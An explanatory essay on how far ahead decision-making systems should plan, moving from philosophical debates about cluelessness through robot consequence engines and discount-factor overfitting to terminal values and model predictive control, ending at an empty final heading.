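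Counting later effects for less is reasonable only if they don't usually reverse the comparison between actions. Moore tentatively defends this assumption. He argues that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever action a person chooses, and the action's own effects become small changes spread over a wide area. He adds that without a proof of the assumption, nobody has rational grounds for calling one action even probably right and another wrong.

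Moore holds that forecasts are useful for at most a few centuries, so his argument does not support a horizon of a minute or a month. But his condition applies to a cut-off of any length. A forecast horizon always satisfies it, but a two-step cut-off fails it in the hazard fork.

Seventy years after Moore, Smart assumed that the distant effects of an act quickly approach zero, like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. He needed this assumption because people usually don't know whether remote effects will be good or bad. He made an exception for Adam and Eve deciding whether to have children, because the whole human race depends on their choice. Ordinary parents can ignore the distant future, on his account, because if they have no descendants, other people will presumably have more. Smart found the assumption plausible but admitted that he didn't know how to prove it.

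Many effects, such as an unpaid debt, an infection or a new habit, grow within a year instead of fading. An effect fades when something returns the situation to the same state regardless of which action was taken. If the heating warms a room by an extra degree this morning, the room will be back at its usual temperature tonight. Nothing similar restores a deleted file with no backup or undoes a serious injury, so a short horizon is riskier when an action could cause harm of this kind.

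Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the assumption that an act's effects fade like ripples over the long run. Helping an old woman across the road slightly changes when she, the helper and anyone they delay arrive elsewhere. A delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives that day, and the helper's choice then contributes to everything that child later does.

She also rejects the idea that such effects cancel out. If the effects are independent, equal in size, and equally likely to be good or bad, their total behaves like a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects, so quadrupling the number of effects roughly doubles it.

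However, a child conceived on the day of the action is born about nine months later, so almost everything the child does falls outside a one-year horizon. Greaves's strongest example against Smart therefore has little bearing on the choice between a horizon of a day and one of a year.

### Lenman's cluelessness objection

The philosopher James Lenman used the same facts to object to *consequentialism*, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Actions that affect which people will exist usually have vast consequences that nobody can trace. Many important actions do this, and a very large number of seemingly trivial ones help bring such actions about. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't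 guide anyone.

Greaves agrees that nobody can know which action will actually turn out better, but she argues that people can still compare expected values. Suppose a distant event could turn out in two ways, worth V₁ and V₂. Let p be the probability that helping the old woman leads to the first and not helping leads to the second, and let 1−p be the probability of the reverse. The event then adds this much to the expected advantage of helping:

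p(V₁ − V₂) + (1−p)(V₂ − V₁) = (2p − 1)(V₁ − V₂)

For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. So p is 1/2 and the expression is zero, however large the difference between V₁ and V₂.

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favors any of them. The principle contradicts itself when applied without limits. If someone is about to take a book of unknown color from a shelf, the probability of red is 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if the options are ten colors including red. Greaves replies that this only shows the principle needs restricting. Statisticians make a similar assumption when they analyze medical trials. The two stories about the dictator also match exactly, so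 there is no rival way to divide the possibilities.

Greaves thinks a different kind of case is a real problem. Charities that distribute bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, which probably also affects population size. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. She calls this *complex* cluelessness because the arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference can't settle them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her line between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

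Complex cases also arise within a year. One more notification may bring a user back or wear them out, and these possibilities are not symmetric either. An operator can test which effect is larger by sending different numbers of messages to different groups, but nobody can run that kind of experiment on the population of the next century.

Lenman's objection is weaker still when decisions are repeated. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that people can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though they can't trace the effects of a single act. This reply fits automated systems well, because a system applies one policy to thousands of cases and its operator can compare average outcomes.

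Other replies defend consequentialism but don't help anyone choose a time horizon. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that cluelessness is no worse for consequentialism than general skepticism is for the belief in a real world. A forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the question of what matters comes before whether people can reliably track it.

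### Robots that simulate the next ten seconds

A system that could in principle foresee a year of consequences might still not have time to calculate them. The philosopher Colin Allen and his co-authors Gary Varner and Jason Zinser wrote about the computational burden of judging by consequences in 2000. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen says there isn't enough time in the world to compute all the consequences. He concludes that dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in certain ways, are an essential part of moral agency.

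Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that calculates a small part of its actions' consequences. The robot, A, crosses a 220 by 180 cm arena to reach a goal. A virtual hole 60 cm square lies in the way, and a second robot, H, represents a human who can't see it. Twice a second, A's "consequence engine" simulates what would happen to both robots over the next 10 seconds if A took each of about 30 possible actions.

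In an example of the method, each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If A turns left or stands still, it scores 0, but H falls into the hole and scores 10. If A moves ahead and to the right, the two collide at low speed and each scores 4. When H is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, A picks the action least dangerous for H, so here it chooses the collision.

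Limited computing time determined the 10-second horizon. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second between decisions, enough for 30 actions of 10 seconds each. With a 60-second horizon, it could simulate only five actions in that time. If the robot could switch to any of the 30 actions after 5 seconds, there would be 900 possible sequences, and simulating them would take more than 15 times as long, even if the simulator ran each shared first half only once.

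A didn't have to simulate its whole journey, because a separate score for distance drew it toward the goal. That score alone would have led A straight into the hole. With the simulations, A avoided the hole every time, and it intercepted H in every run where H was heading for the hole.

The researchers then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. In one run, A detected danger to both after 5.7 seconds but couldn't choose between them, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. When A did save one, it was usually because small differences in timing made the engine detect one danger first. With a longer horizon, A might have detected the danger sooner, but it would still have had no reason to choose one robot over the other.

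These results show that looking 10 seconds ahead can be enough when the harm happens within that time. The conditions were also easy, because an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and H followed a simple program that the simulator could reproduce. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

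In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) extended the approach to humanoid robots. Their "Ethical Layer" checks proposed behavior before the robot carries it out. In principle, it can check a whole goal, such as delivering a package to a certain room, by working out the movements required and simulating them. The horizon then extends to the end of the job. Vanderelst and Winfield cite evidence that people consider only two or three strategies at a time, and they suggest that robots could do the same to avoid delays. Considering fewer options would also let a robot look further ahead with the same computing power.

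### Rules in place of prediction

A fixed rule can let a system with a short horizon act as if it had looked much further ahead. For example, a limit of five messages a week, based on a year of data about when users leave, lets a system that plans only one day ahead account for users gradually tiring of messages. *The Ethical Event Horizon* (2025) similarly describes human ethical norms as "cognitive compression algorithms" that people need because their working memory is limited.

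Smart recommends following rules when there is no time to think or when thinking isn't worth the effort. A man about to save a drowning person has no time to consider whether that person is a dangerous criminal. He knows rescue is almost always right, so he jumps in. Smart adds that rules can protect people from their own bias. For example, someone tempted by a better-paid job might underestimate the harm of breaking a promise.

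Smart (1956) says that a person must break a rule whenever breaking it has better total consequences than following it. Moore thought people should never break a generally useful rule, because they are more likely to be wrong about an exception than right. Smart thinks Moore exaggerates both how useful rules are and how biased people are.

For a machine, the answer depends on how well it detects exceptions and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 990 of 1,000 cases. A predictor catches 9 of the 10 exceptions but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the ordinary cases, or about 50. Always following the rule leads to 10 mistakes, while breaking it whenever the predictor raises an alarm leads to about 51, which supports Moore. But if missing a real exception does ten times as much harm as breaking the rule needlessly, following the rule does 100 units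 of harm and following the predictor does about 60.

The main objection to rules is that they fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* reports Roger Clarke's view that an engineer could well conclude from Asimov's stories that rules are not an effective way to build robots that must behave morally. Rules can also conflict with each other, and a single rule can require conflicting actions, as it did when A had two robots to save.

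Prediction can also fail in new situations. Winfield and colleagues' robot relied on a world model that its builders had programmed in advance, and it couldn't respond to changes in its environment. If someone had added a second hole that wasn't in the model, the robot's simulations would have shown a safe path straight across it.

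## When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

The robot that guarded its companion from a hole had time to simulate about 30 actions per decision, too few to try every sequence of two actions. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With b possible actions at each step and a horizon of H steps, there are b^H sequences to compare. For 10 actions and 10 steps, that is ten billion.

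The usual reason for planning over a shorter period than the one that matters is to save computing time. But a shorter horizon can lead to better decisions even when computing time is unlimited, because most systems plan with an imperfect model of the world.

### The cost of search depth

The figure of ten billion assumes that each action has only one possible result. If each of 10 actions can lead to any of 1,000 situations, the full tree has 10,000 branches at every step and 10⁴⁰ paths after ten steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) replaces this tree with a random sample of it. For each action, the algorithm draws a fixed number of possible results from a simulator, then does the same from each situation it reaches. The paper proves that a vanishing fraction of the full tree is enough to find a near-optimal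 action. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many situations exist.

The sampled tree grows exponentially with depth. With five draws per action, it has 50 branches at every step, which gives about 10¹⁷ paths after ten steps and about 10³⁴ after twenty. A planner that has only a black-box simulator cannot avoid this growth in the worst case.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids the branching by drawing one shared set of situations for each future step. The planner compares every candidate action against the same set, giving more weight to the situations that the action is likely to produce. With 1,000 situations per step and 10 actions in each, a step takes 10 million comparisons (1,000 × 10 × 1,000), so planning 20 steps ahead takes twice as many as planning 10.

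The shared situations must be plausible results of many different actions. If each action leads somewhere different, few of the samples are relevant to any one action. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that, with enough overlap and under some further conditions, the error grows only polynomially with the horizon. In their simulations of continuous control, the method either did much better than tree-based planners on long horizons or came close to the best possible result.

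Longer steps also reduce the computation needed for planning. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) describes a planner that learns from trajectories with most of their points removed. If only every fifth point is kept, a plan of the same duration needs about a fifth as many pieces, but the plan doesn't specify what happens between the points.

Many problems are also easier than the worst case, in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward and a system may have to try nearly every sequence to find it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined 155 game and maze problems, 10 to 200 steps long, in which the results of actions are never random. For each action, they calculated the average total reward if the system took that action and then played at random to the end. In about two-thirds of the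 problems, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal.

PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 95 of the problems. Of those, 80 had this property, compared with only 24 of the 60 problems it failed to solve. In many of the other problems, an exhaustive search of a few steps followed by random play is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues call their measure of the search required the "effective horizon", which is unrelated to 1/(1−γ). Late rewards can still matter in these games, because the random play continues to the end and collects them.

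### Why a larger γ allows more mistakes

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives nothing, and the two lead to different situations that each give 0.5 per step from then on. The first action is better. But the system has only a handful of observations, and from these it estimates that the situation after the second action gives 0.55 per step. At γ = 0.99, the error of 0.05 per step adds up to 4.95, so the system gives up a certain reward of 1 for a gain that doesn't exist. At γ = 0.9, the same error adds up to only 0.45, and the system correctly chooses the first action.

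Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved a theorem about this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They use separate discount factors for evaluation and planning. The evaluation factor γₑ is fixed by the problem, while the engineer can set the planning factor γ to any value up to γₑ. The system estimates a model from data, uses γ to find the policy that would be best if the model were true, and follows that policy in the real world. The *planning loss* is how far this policy falls short of the best policy when both are evaluated on the real problem using γₑ.

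Their explanation is overfitting, which in statistics means choosing a rule that matches accidents in the data. The risk grows with the number of rules to choose from. Here the candidates are policies, and γ limits how many of them can win. Take the states, actions and rewards as fixed, and count the policies that would be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities:

- At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). No model error can mislead a system that ignores what happens next.
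- As γ rises, candidates join the list and none leave it.
- For γ close enough to 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies are candidates, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states (provided that some state offers a lower top reward than another).

Jiang and colleagues describe A^(S−2) as "almost all" of the policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, it guarantees only a quarter of them (256 of 1,024). The exact share matters little because the loss bound depends only on the logarithm of the count.

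The proof that no candidate drops out uses a slowed-down world. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in some world, and that world is then changed so that at each step, with probability 10/11, nothing happens. A system with γ = 0.99 looks about ten times as many steps ahead as one with γ = 0.9, but in the slowed world it takes eleven steps on average for anything to happen. The two effects cancel exactly, so the policy that was optimal at 0.9 in the original world is optimal at 0.99 in the slowed one.

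### The two parts of the loss

With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n))

Rewards run from 0 to R, n is the number of times the system has observed each action in each state, and N is the number of candidate policies at γ. The theorem assumes that the rewards are known and the system estimates only the transitions.

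The term before the plus sign is the loss from shortening the horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The term after the plus sign is the loss from estimation error. It rises with γ because errors accumulate over a longer period and more policies become candidates, and it halves when the amount of data quadruples.

The table gives the bound for 10 states and 2 actions, with R = 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, it counts all 1,024 policies as candidates at every γ, which somewhat overstates the estimation error when γ is low.

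| Planning γ | Cost of shortening | Cost of estimation, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 52.2 |

The bound is lowest near γ = 0.9 with 10,000 observations of every action in every state, and near 0.99 with a million. So the theorem explains why an intermediate horizon can be best and why the best horizon lengthens with more data.

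The bound can't be used to choose a horizon. No policy can earn more than 100 in total here, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 95 rules out very little. At γ = 0.9, shortening the horizon already adds 90 to the bound, before any estimation error. With 25 observations per action and state, which is closer to what the experiments used, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, and an engineer who followed it would build a system that doesn't plan ahead at all.

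Jiang and colleagues prove another version for systems that must also estimate the rewards. It replaces the count of policies with *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how closely a set of functions can fit random noise. This measure also rose with γ in their simulations, but they leave a proof to later work.

### What happened in random problems

The experiments showed a benefit with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and γₑ was 0.99. For each problem, they simulated 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with 10 random actions per trajectory. Fifty trajectories contain 500 steps, or about 25 observations for each of the 20 state-action pairs. They then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the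 loss in the true problem.

The loss was lowest at an intermediate γ. Averaged over all the problems, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, so the best effective horizon was under three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. The best γ also rose with more data in almost every individual problem. In a related test, the policy's value calculated with the estimated model kept improving as γ rose, while its value in the true problem improved and then got worse. An engineer who checked a plan only against the model that produced it would therefore always prefer the longest horizon.

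Horizons this short are partly a result of the test problems. When an action can send the system to any of half the states, it has little influence on where the system will be ten steps later. A three-step horizon would do more harm in a task where actions have lasting consequences.

A shorter horizon can give better decisions even when the model is correct, if the system can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a search method that simulates many trajectories and concentrates on the promising ones, on a standard planning task called RockSample. The simulator was exact, but the planner was limited to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. At each limit, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the limit. Deeper search spread the same number of samples over many more possibilities, so the estimates became noisier.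 Computing limits and the risk of overfitting are closely related here, since a faster computer makes a longer horizon both feasible and more reliable.

To choose γ in practice, an engineer can use cross-validation, the standard statistical guard against overfitting:

1. Split the recorded steps at random into three parts.
2. Build a model from two of them and find the best policy at each candidate γ.
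3. Build a second model from the remaining part and calculate how well each policy does there, using γₑ.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and pick the γ with the best average.

On 10,000 random problems, no fixed discount factor γ was best for every amount of data. A γ of 0.3 did badly when data were plentiful, and 0.99 did badly when they were scarce. Choosing γ by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value for every amount of data. However, cross-validation has a known bias toward short-sighted policies, which can look better than they are because a model built from a small held-out part of the data contains less randomness than the real world.

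### Learning enough to look further

If a short horizon compensates for a poor model, the horizon should lengthen as the model improves. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues tested this in *POMRL* (2022) on a system that faced 15 related tasks in a row, with only five observations of each action in each state per task. Their algorithm combines the new observations with an average over all earlier tasks. It gives the average more weight when the tasks are similar and there are few new observations.

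On closely related tasks, the best planning γ rose from below 0.5 at the start to above 0.7 by the end, while γₑ stayed at 0.99. The effective horizon grew from less than 2 steps to more than 3.3, although the amount of data per task didn't change. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed around 0.5. Khetarpal and colleagues tried two schedules that raise γ as experience accumulates, and both led to lower losses than planning at 0.99 from the start.

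This is a reason to treat a short planning horizon as temporary. If an engineer sets γ = 0.5 for a new system with little data and never revisits the setting, the model will eventually become good, but the planner won't use it.

### Which problems lose little

The cost of shortening in the 2015 bound is a worst case, and many problems lose far less. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model and ask which features of a problem limit the loss. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds using two such features:

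- The *value-function variation*, κ, is the difference in value between the best and the worst state to be in, for a system that acts optimally at the planning γ.
- The *action variation* measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. Half of it, called d here, runs from 0 (the choice makes no difference) to 1 (two actions can lead to entirely different states).

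The loss from shortening the horizon is then at most

κ · d(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − d)))

where Lefebvre and Durand set γₑ at the Blackwell threshold, above which the best policy no longer changes. Take γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 again. If d = 1, the limit is 9κ, and since κ can't exceed 10 when rewards are at most 1, the worst case is the same 90 as before. But if the best state is worth only 1 more than the worst, the loss is at most 9.

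A small κ means that no situation is much worse than any other in the long run, usually because the system can recover quickly. A small κ is more useful than a small action variation, which lowers the limit only when the variation is tiny. The limit is still 8.3κ at d = 0.1 and 4.5κ at d = 0.01.

If actions don't affect later states, d is 0 and a myopic system loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand mention recommender systems in which today's recommendation doesn't affect the results of tomorrow's. LinkedIn's notifications are a counterexample, because each message can make the user less receptive to the next.

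### When the system can't observe everything

Most real systems receive incomplete information about their situation, a condition called *partial observability*. Lefebvre and Durand argue that this favors shorter horizons. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states, then merged states so that the system could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell threshold tended to be lower when there were fewer observations. With only one, γ = 0 was already optimal, because every action leads back to the same observation and the actions differ only in their immediate reward.

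They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and varying amounts of random noise in the sensor readings. For each combination of γ and noise, they trained 10 controllers and tested each on 100 starting conditions. Without noise, the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better. With heavy noise, no controller learned the task.

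One limitation of the merged-state experiments is that the system acts only on its latest observation and remembers nothing, so it can't benefit from gathering information. Partial observability had the opposite effect in the Diagnosis task, where the planner combined the results of several tests and did better by looking further ahead. A system that can run another test and remember the result may therefore need a longer horizon than one that can't.

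### Errors that build on each other

A model can be wrong even when it has plenty of data. If a robot's model leaves out a wall, for example, more data from an open room won't correct it. Such errors grow as the planner looks further ahead, because it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If a model predicts the next situation correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, a chain of 10 predictions is right 60% of the time and a chain of 50 is right 8% of the time.

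A model may be accurate in some places and useless in others, so a single horizon for the whole problem is a poor compromise. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the horizon separately for each state. They prove that the error in a state's value after H simulated steps is at most

K · (γ·w(0) + γ²·w(1) + … + γ^H·w(H−1))

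where w(t) is the expected distance between the predicted and the actual next state, t steps ahead, and K measures how sharply the estimated value can change between neighboring states. Apart from K, this is a discounted sum like the one for rewards. A system can therefore learn to predict its own accumulated model error with the methods it already uses to predict reward. The planner calculates values for several horizons and gives less weight to those with a large predicted error.

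Xiao and colleagues tested the method in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and produced random positions in the fourth. A planner that always simulated five steps never settled on a working policy. The adaptive planner used simulations only in the three rooms where the model was accurate. It learned faster than a system with no model and did better than planners with fixed horizons of one and three steps.

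The results were weaker when the system had to learn its model during the task. The best fixed horizon was a single step in every test, and the adaptive method did no better than the alternatives because the model changed faster than the system could learn where the model was wrong. The adaptive method did better only after the researchers trained the model on the half of the data with the smallest errors, which made the model reliable in fewer places. These comparisons used five runs each.

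With a shortened simulation, the planner still accounts for later rewards, because it adds an estimate of them, learned from experience, at the end of each simulation. In the maze, that estimate used a γ of 0.98, so rewards 50 steps away still had 36% of their weight. Xiao and colleagues shortened only the period over which the system relied on its model, whereas Jiang and colleagues lowered γ itself, which reduces the weight of all later rewards.

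### When the main harm comes late

Lowering γ is a mistake if the largest consequence lies beyond the shorter horizon. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 after 50 steps. The discounted expected loss is 60.5 at γ = 0.99, so the system skips the action, but only 0.52 at γ = 0.9, so the system takes it.

In this case, the shorter horizon is still worse when the data are poor. If the model puts the chance of harm at 1%, a tenth of the true figure, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 is still 6.1 and the system still declines. In the earlier example with payments of 0.5 and 0.55, the apparent difference between the two futures came entirely from estimation error, so ignoring it was right. A shorter horizon helps when distant differences are small compared with the errors in estimating them, but it leads to worse decisions when those differences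 are large, even if the estimates are bad.

The random problems contain no such cases. Their average rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and the system is unlikely to get trapped because every action can lead to half of the states. So the finding that an effective horizon of two or three steps was best doesn't carry over to a drug that damages the kidneys after eight months. The bound allows for large harms, but it becomes weaker because its R must cover the whole range from the worst outcome to the best. A possible loss of 1,000 makes the guaranteed limit about 1,000 times as high.

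Cross-validation may not catch the error either. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 steps, a data set of 500 steps has a 95% chance of not containing it. Neither the planning model nor the held-out model would then include the harm, and the test could favor a short horizon that is dangerous. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because a system can't plan for an event missing from its model.

An operator who has learned about the harm in some other way has better options than raising γ for every decision. They can forbid the action and keep the short horizon for everything else. If the harm depends on circumstances the system can observe, they can instead subtract an estimate of it from the score at the end of each short plan.

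## What stands in for the time beyond the horizon

A *terminal value* is an estimate, added at the end of a plan, of what everything after the plan is worth. A plan that simply stops at a cut-off has one too, because stopping there amounts to setting the value of everything later to zero.

Suppose a battery holds 10 kWh, which its owner can sell today at €0.20 per kWh or tomorrow at €0.40. A plan that ends tonight counts €2.00 for selling and nothing for waiting, so it sells, and the owner misses out on €4.00 tomorrow. If the plan credits €0.35 for every kWh left in the battery tonight, waiting is worth €3.50 and the battery stays full. With a credit of €0.15, waiting is worth only €1.50 and the plan sells.

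Any credit above €0.20 leads to the right choice today, so the estimate can be far from the true €0.40 and still work. But if the owner uses a credit of €0.50 again tomorrow, selling would bring €4.00 and holding would count as €5.00, so the battery would stay full at the best price.

### Plans that use everything up

When the terminal value is zero, anything left at the end of a plan has no value, so the optimal plan empties the battery, runs down the stock and skips the last round of maintenance. This does no harm if the operator replans often and the end is far enough away, because the operator carries out only the start of each plan. In the example above, the plan covered a single day, and the operator carried out all of it, including the end.

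*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) suggests two remedies. The first is to solve the problem with a terminal value of zero, which also gives a value for each energy level at the start of the plan. The operator then solves the problem again with those values as the terminal values, and repeats this until the bids stop changing. In an informal trial, the resulting policy no longer emptied the battery at the end. The second remedy is to end the plan when the battery would be nearly empty anyway, such as just after a period of high prices, so that zero is close to the right terminal value.

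A long enough plan needs no terminal value. The forecast-horizon test by Prat and colleagues checks whether a plan is long enough by comparing ending with the storage empty to ending with it full. If the plan passes, no terminal value for the leftover energy can change what the operator should do in the committed period.

The test covered four simulated storage systems, using Danish electricity prices from September to December 2024 and committing to 24 hours of decisions at a time. For a battery that fills in 12 hours and empties in 9, the shortest sufficient horizon was often longer than the commonly used 48 hours. For storage about five times slower, it was always well above 48 hours. The longest was 410 hours, or about 17 days.

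Part of the reason is physical. The slow system's battery holds 50 kWh, and its level can rise by at most 0.9 kWh an hour or fall by at most 1.11 kWh. To pass the test, the plan must be long enough for the battery to get from its level at the end of the committed day to either empty or full. Those two distances add up to 50 kWh, so the slower of the two takes at least 25 hours. With the committed day included, no plan shorter than 49 hours can pass if the battery starts half full, whatever the prices.

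*On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) objects that the test may overestimate the horizon when many plans are equally good. However, the algorithm by Prat and colleagues includes an extra calculation that searches those plans for a matching pair.

A longer horizon also relies on price forecasts that get worse with distance. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) found that the most profitable planning horizon shrank roughly in proportion as forecast uncertainty grew. A horizon long enough to make a terminal value unnecessary can therefore be much longer than the forecasts can support.

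### Rolling-horizon control

Planning over a fixed length of time and then replanning is *rolling-horizon control*. Engineers also call it receding-horizon control or *model predictive control*. The controller repeats four operations:

1. Measure the present state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of H actions with the best total, including the terminal value of the state it leads to.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest.
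4. Move the window forward by one step and start again.

The total in the second operation is

r(0) + r(1) + … + r(H−1) + V(s(H))

where r(k) is the reward k steps ahead, s(H) is the state at the end of the plan and V is its terminal value. With discounting, the last term becomes γ^H·V(s(H)). If V were exactly the best total obtainable from each state, a one-step plan would choose as well as an endless one. If V is zero everywhere, the formula is a plain cut-off.

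Control engineers usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and their first concern is *stability*. A controller is stable if a system that starts near its target stays near it and eventually settles there. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) notes that replacing one endless plan with a series of short ones can make a controller unstable.

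For example, suppose a system's deviation from its target, x, doubles at every step unless the controller makes a correction, u. The next deviation is 2x + u, and each step incurs a penalty of x² + u². The table compares controllers that start with a deviation of 1.

| Plan length | Terminal cost | Each deviation as a multiple of the last | Total cost over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | none | 2 | unlimited |
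| 2 steps | none | 1 | unlimited |
| 3 steps | none | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 steps | none | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| 1 step | 2x² | 0.67 | 5.000 |
| 1 step | 4.236x² | 0.38 | 4.236 (the minimum) |
| 1 step | 10x² | 0.18 | 4.453 |

Without a terminal cost, the one-step controller never makes a correction, because a correction adds a penalty now and helps only at the next step. Replanning doesn't help, since every new plan has the same defect. The two-step controller corrects just enough to keep the deviation constant. A one-step plan is optimal if it includes the right terminal cost.

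### What theory guarantees

Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, set out the standard conditions for a terminal cost that guarantees stability. The model must be accurate, and the cost of a step must grow with the distance from the target. The engineer also needs a region around the target and a simple fallback rule for controlling the system there:

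- The fallback rule respects the system's limits and never takes it out of the region.
- Under that rule, the terminal cost falls at each step by at least the cost of the step.
- Every plan ends inside the region.

If a valid first plan exists, the controller will then find a valid plan at every later step, and the system will stay within its limits and settle at the target. The total cost over all time will not exceed that of the first plan, including its terminal cost. These guarantees require a further technical condition, but they hold for plans of any length, even a single step.

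In the proof, the actions left in the old plan after one step, plus one action from the fallback rule, form a new valid plan. Its cost is no more than the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just completed. The controller chooses a plan that costs no more than this one, so the planned cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target.

In the example, a terminal cost meets the second condition if it is at least 4.236x². With a terminal cost of 10x², the first plan has a cost of 4.64 and the controller incurs 4.453, so the guarantee holds. With 2x², the plan has a cost of 3.67 but the controller incurs 5. The system still settles, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

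Similar guarantees hold without a terminal cost if the horizon is long enough. They require a constant C such that, from any state, the best plan of any length has a total cost of at most C times the lowest possible cost of the current step. C is small when the system can return to its target quickly and at low cost. The controller is then stable for any horizon beyond a certain length, and its total cost is at most 1/α times the minimum, where α rises toward 1 as the horizon grows.

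Researchers have gradually reduced the horizon that this guarantee requires, from roughly C² steps to 2C·ln C and then to C·ln C. In the example, where C is 4.236, these formulas give about 18, 12 and 6 steps, although three are enough. The last formula is close to the best possible for all systems with a given C, but a particular system may need far fewer steps. If C is 100, the last formula gives about 460 steps, which may be too many to calculate in time.

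Köhler and colleagues also describe several cases in which a longer horizon is not a reliable remedy:

- Below the guaranteed length, adding steps can make a stable controller unstable. This happens even in simple systems such as water tanks or weights on springs.
- With hard limits, a horizon that is too short can lead the system into a state from which no valid plan exists.
- If the cheapest way to run a system is a repeating cycle, the result can be arbitrarily far from the best at any horizon. One remedy is to carry out several steps of each plan before replanning.
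- For goals such as profit, where there is no target state to settle at, the theory gives few usable figures for the horizon.

Terminal conditions also have drawbacks. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes that requiring every plan to end in a specified region usually reduces the number of starting states from which the controller works. The region and its fallback rule can also be hard to design.

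Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) avoid this design work in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* by adding a few steps to the plan and multiplying the cost of those steps by a weight. In the example, three extra steps have a minimum cost of 4x², just short of the 4.236x² required. A weight of 1.1 raises this to 4.4x², which is enough. Perez and colleagues prove that a larger weight extends the guarantee to more starting states. But a larger weight may also make the controller correct too hard, as the exaggerated terminal cost of 10x² does in the table.

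### When replanning comes too late

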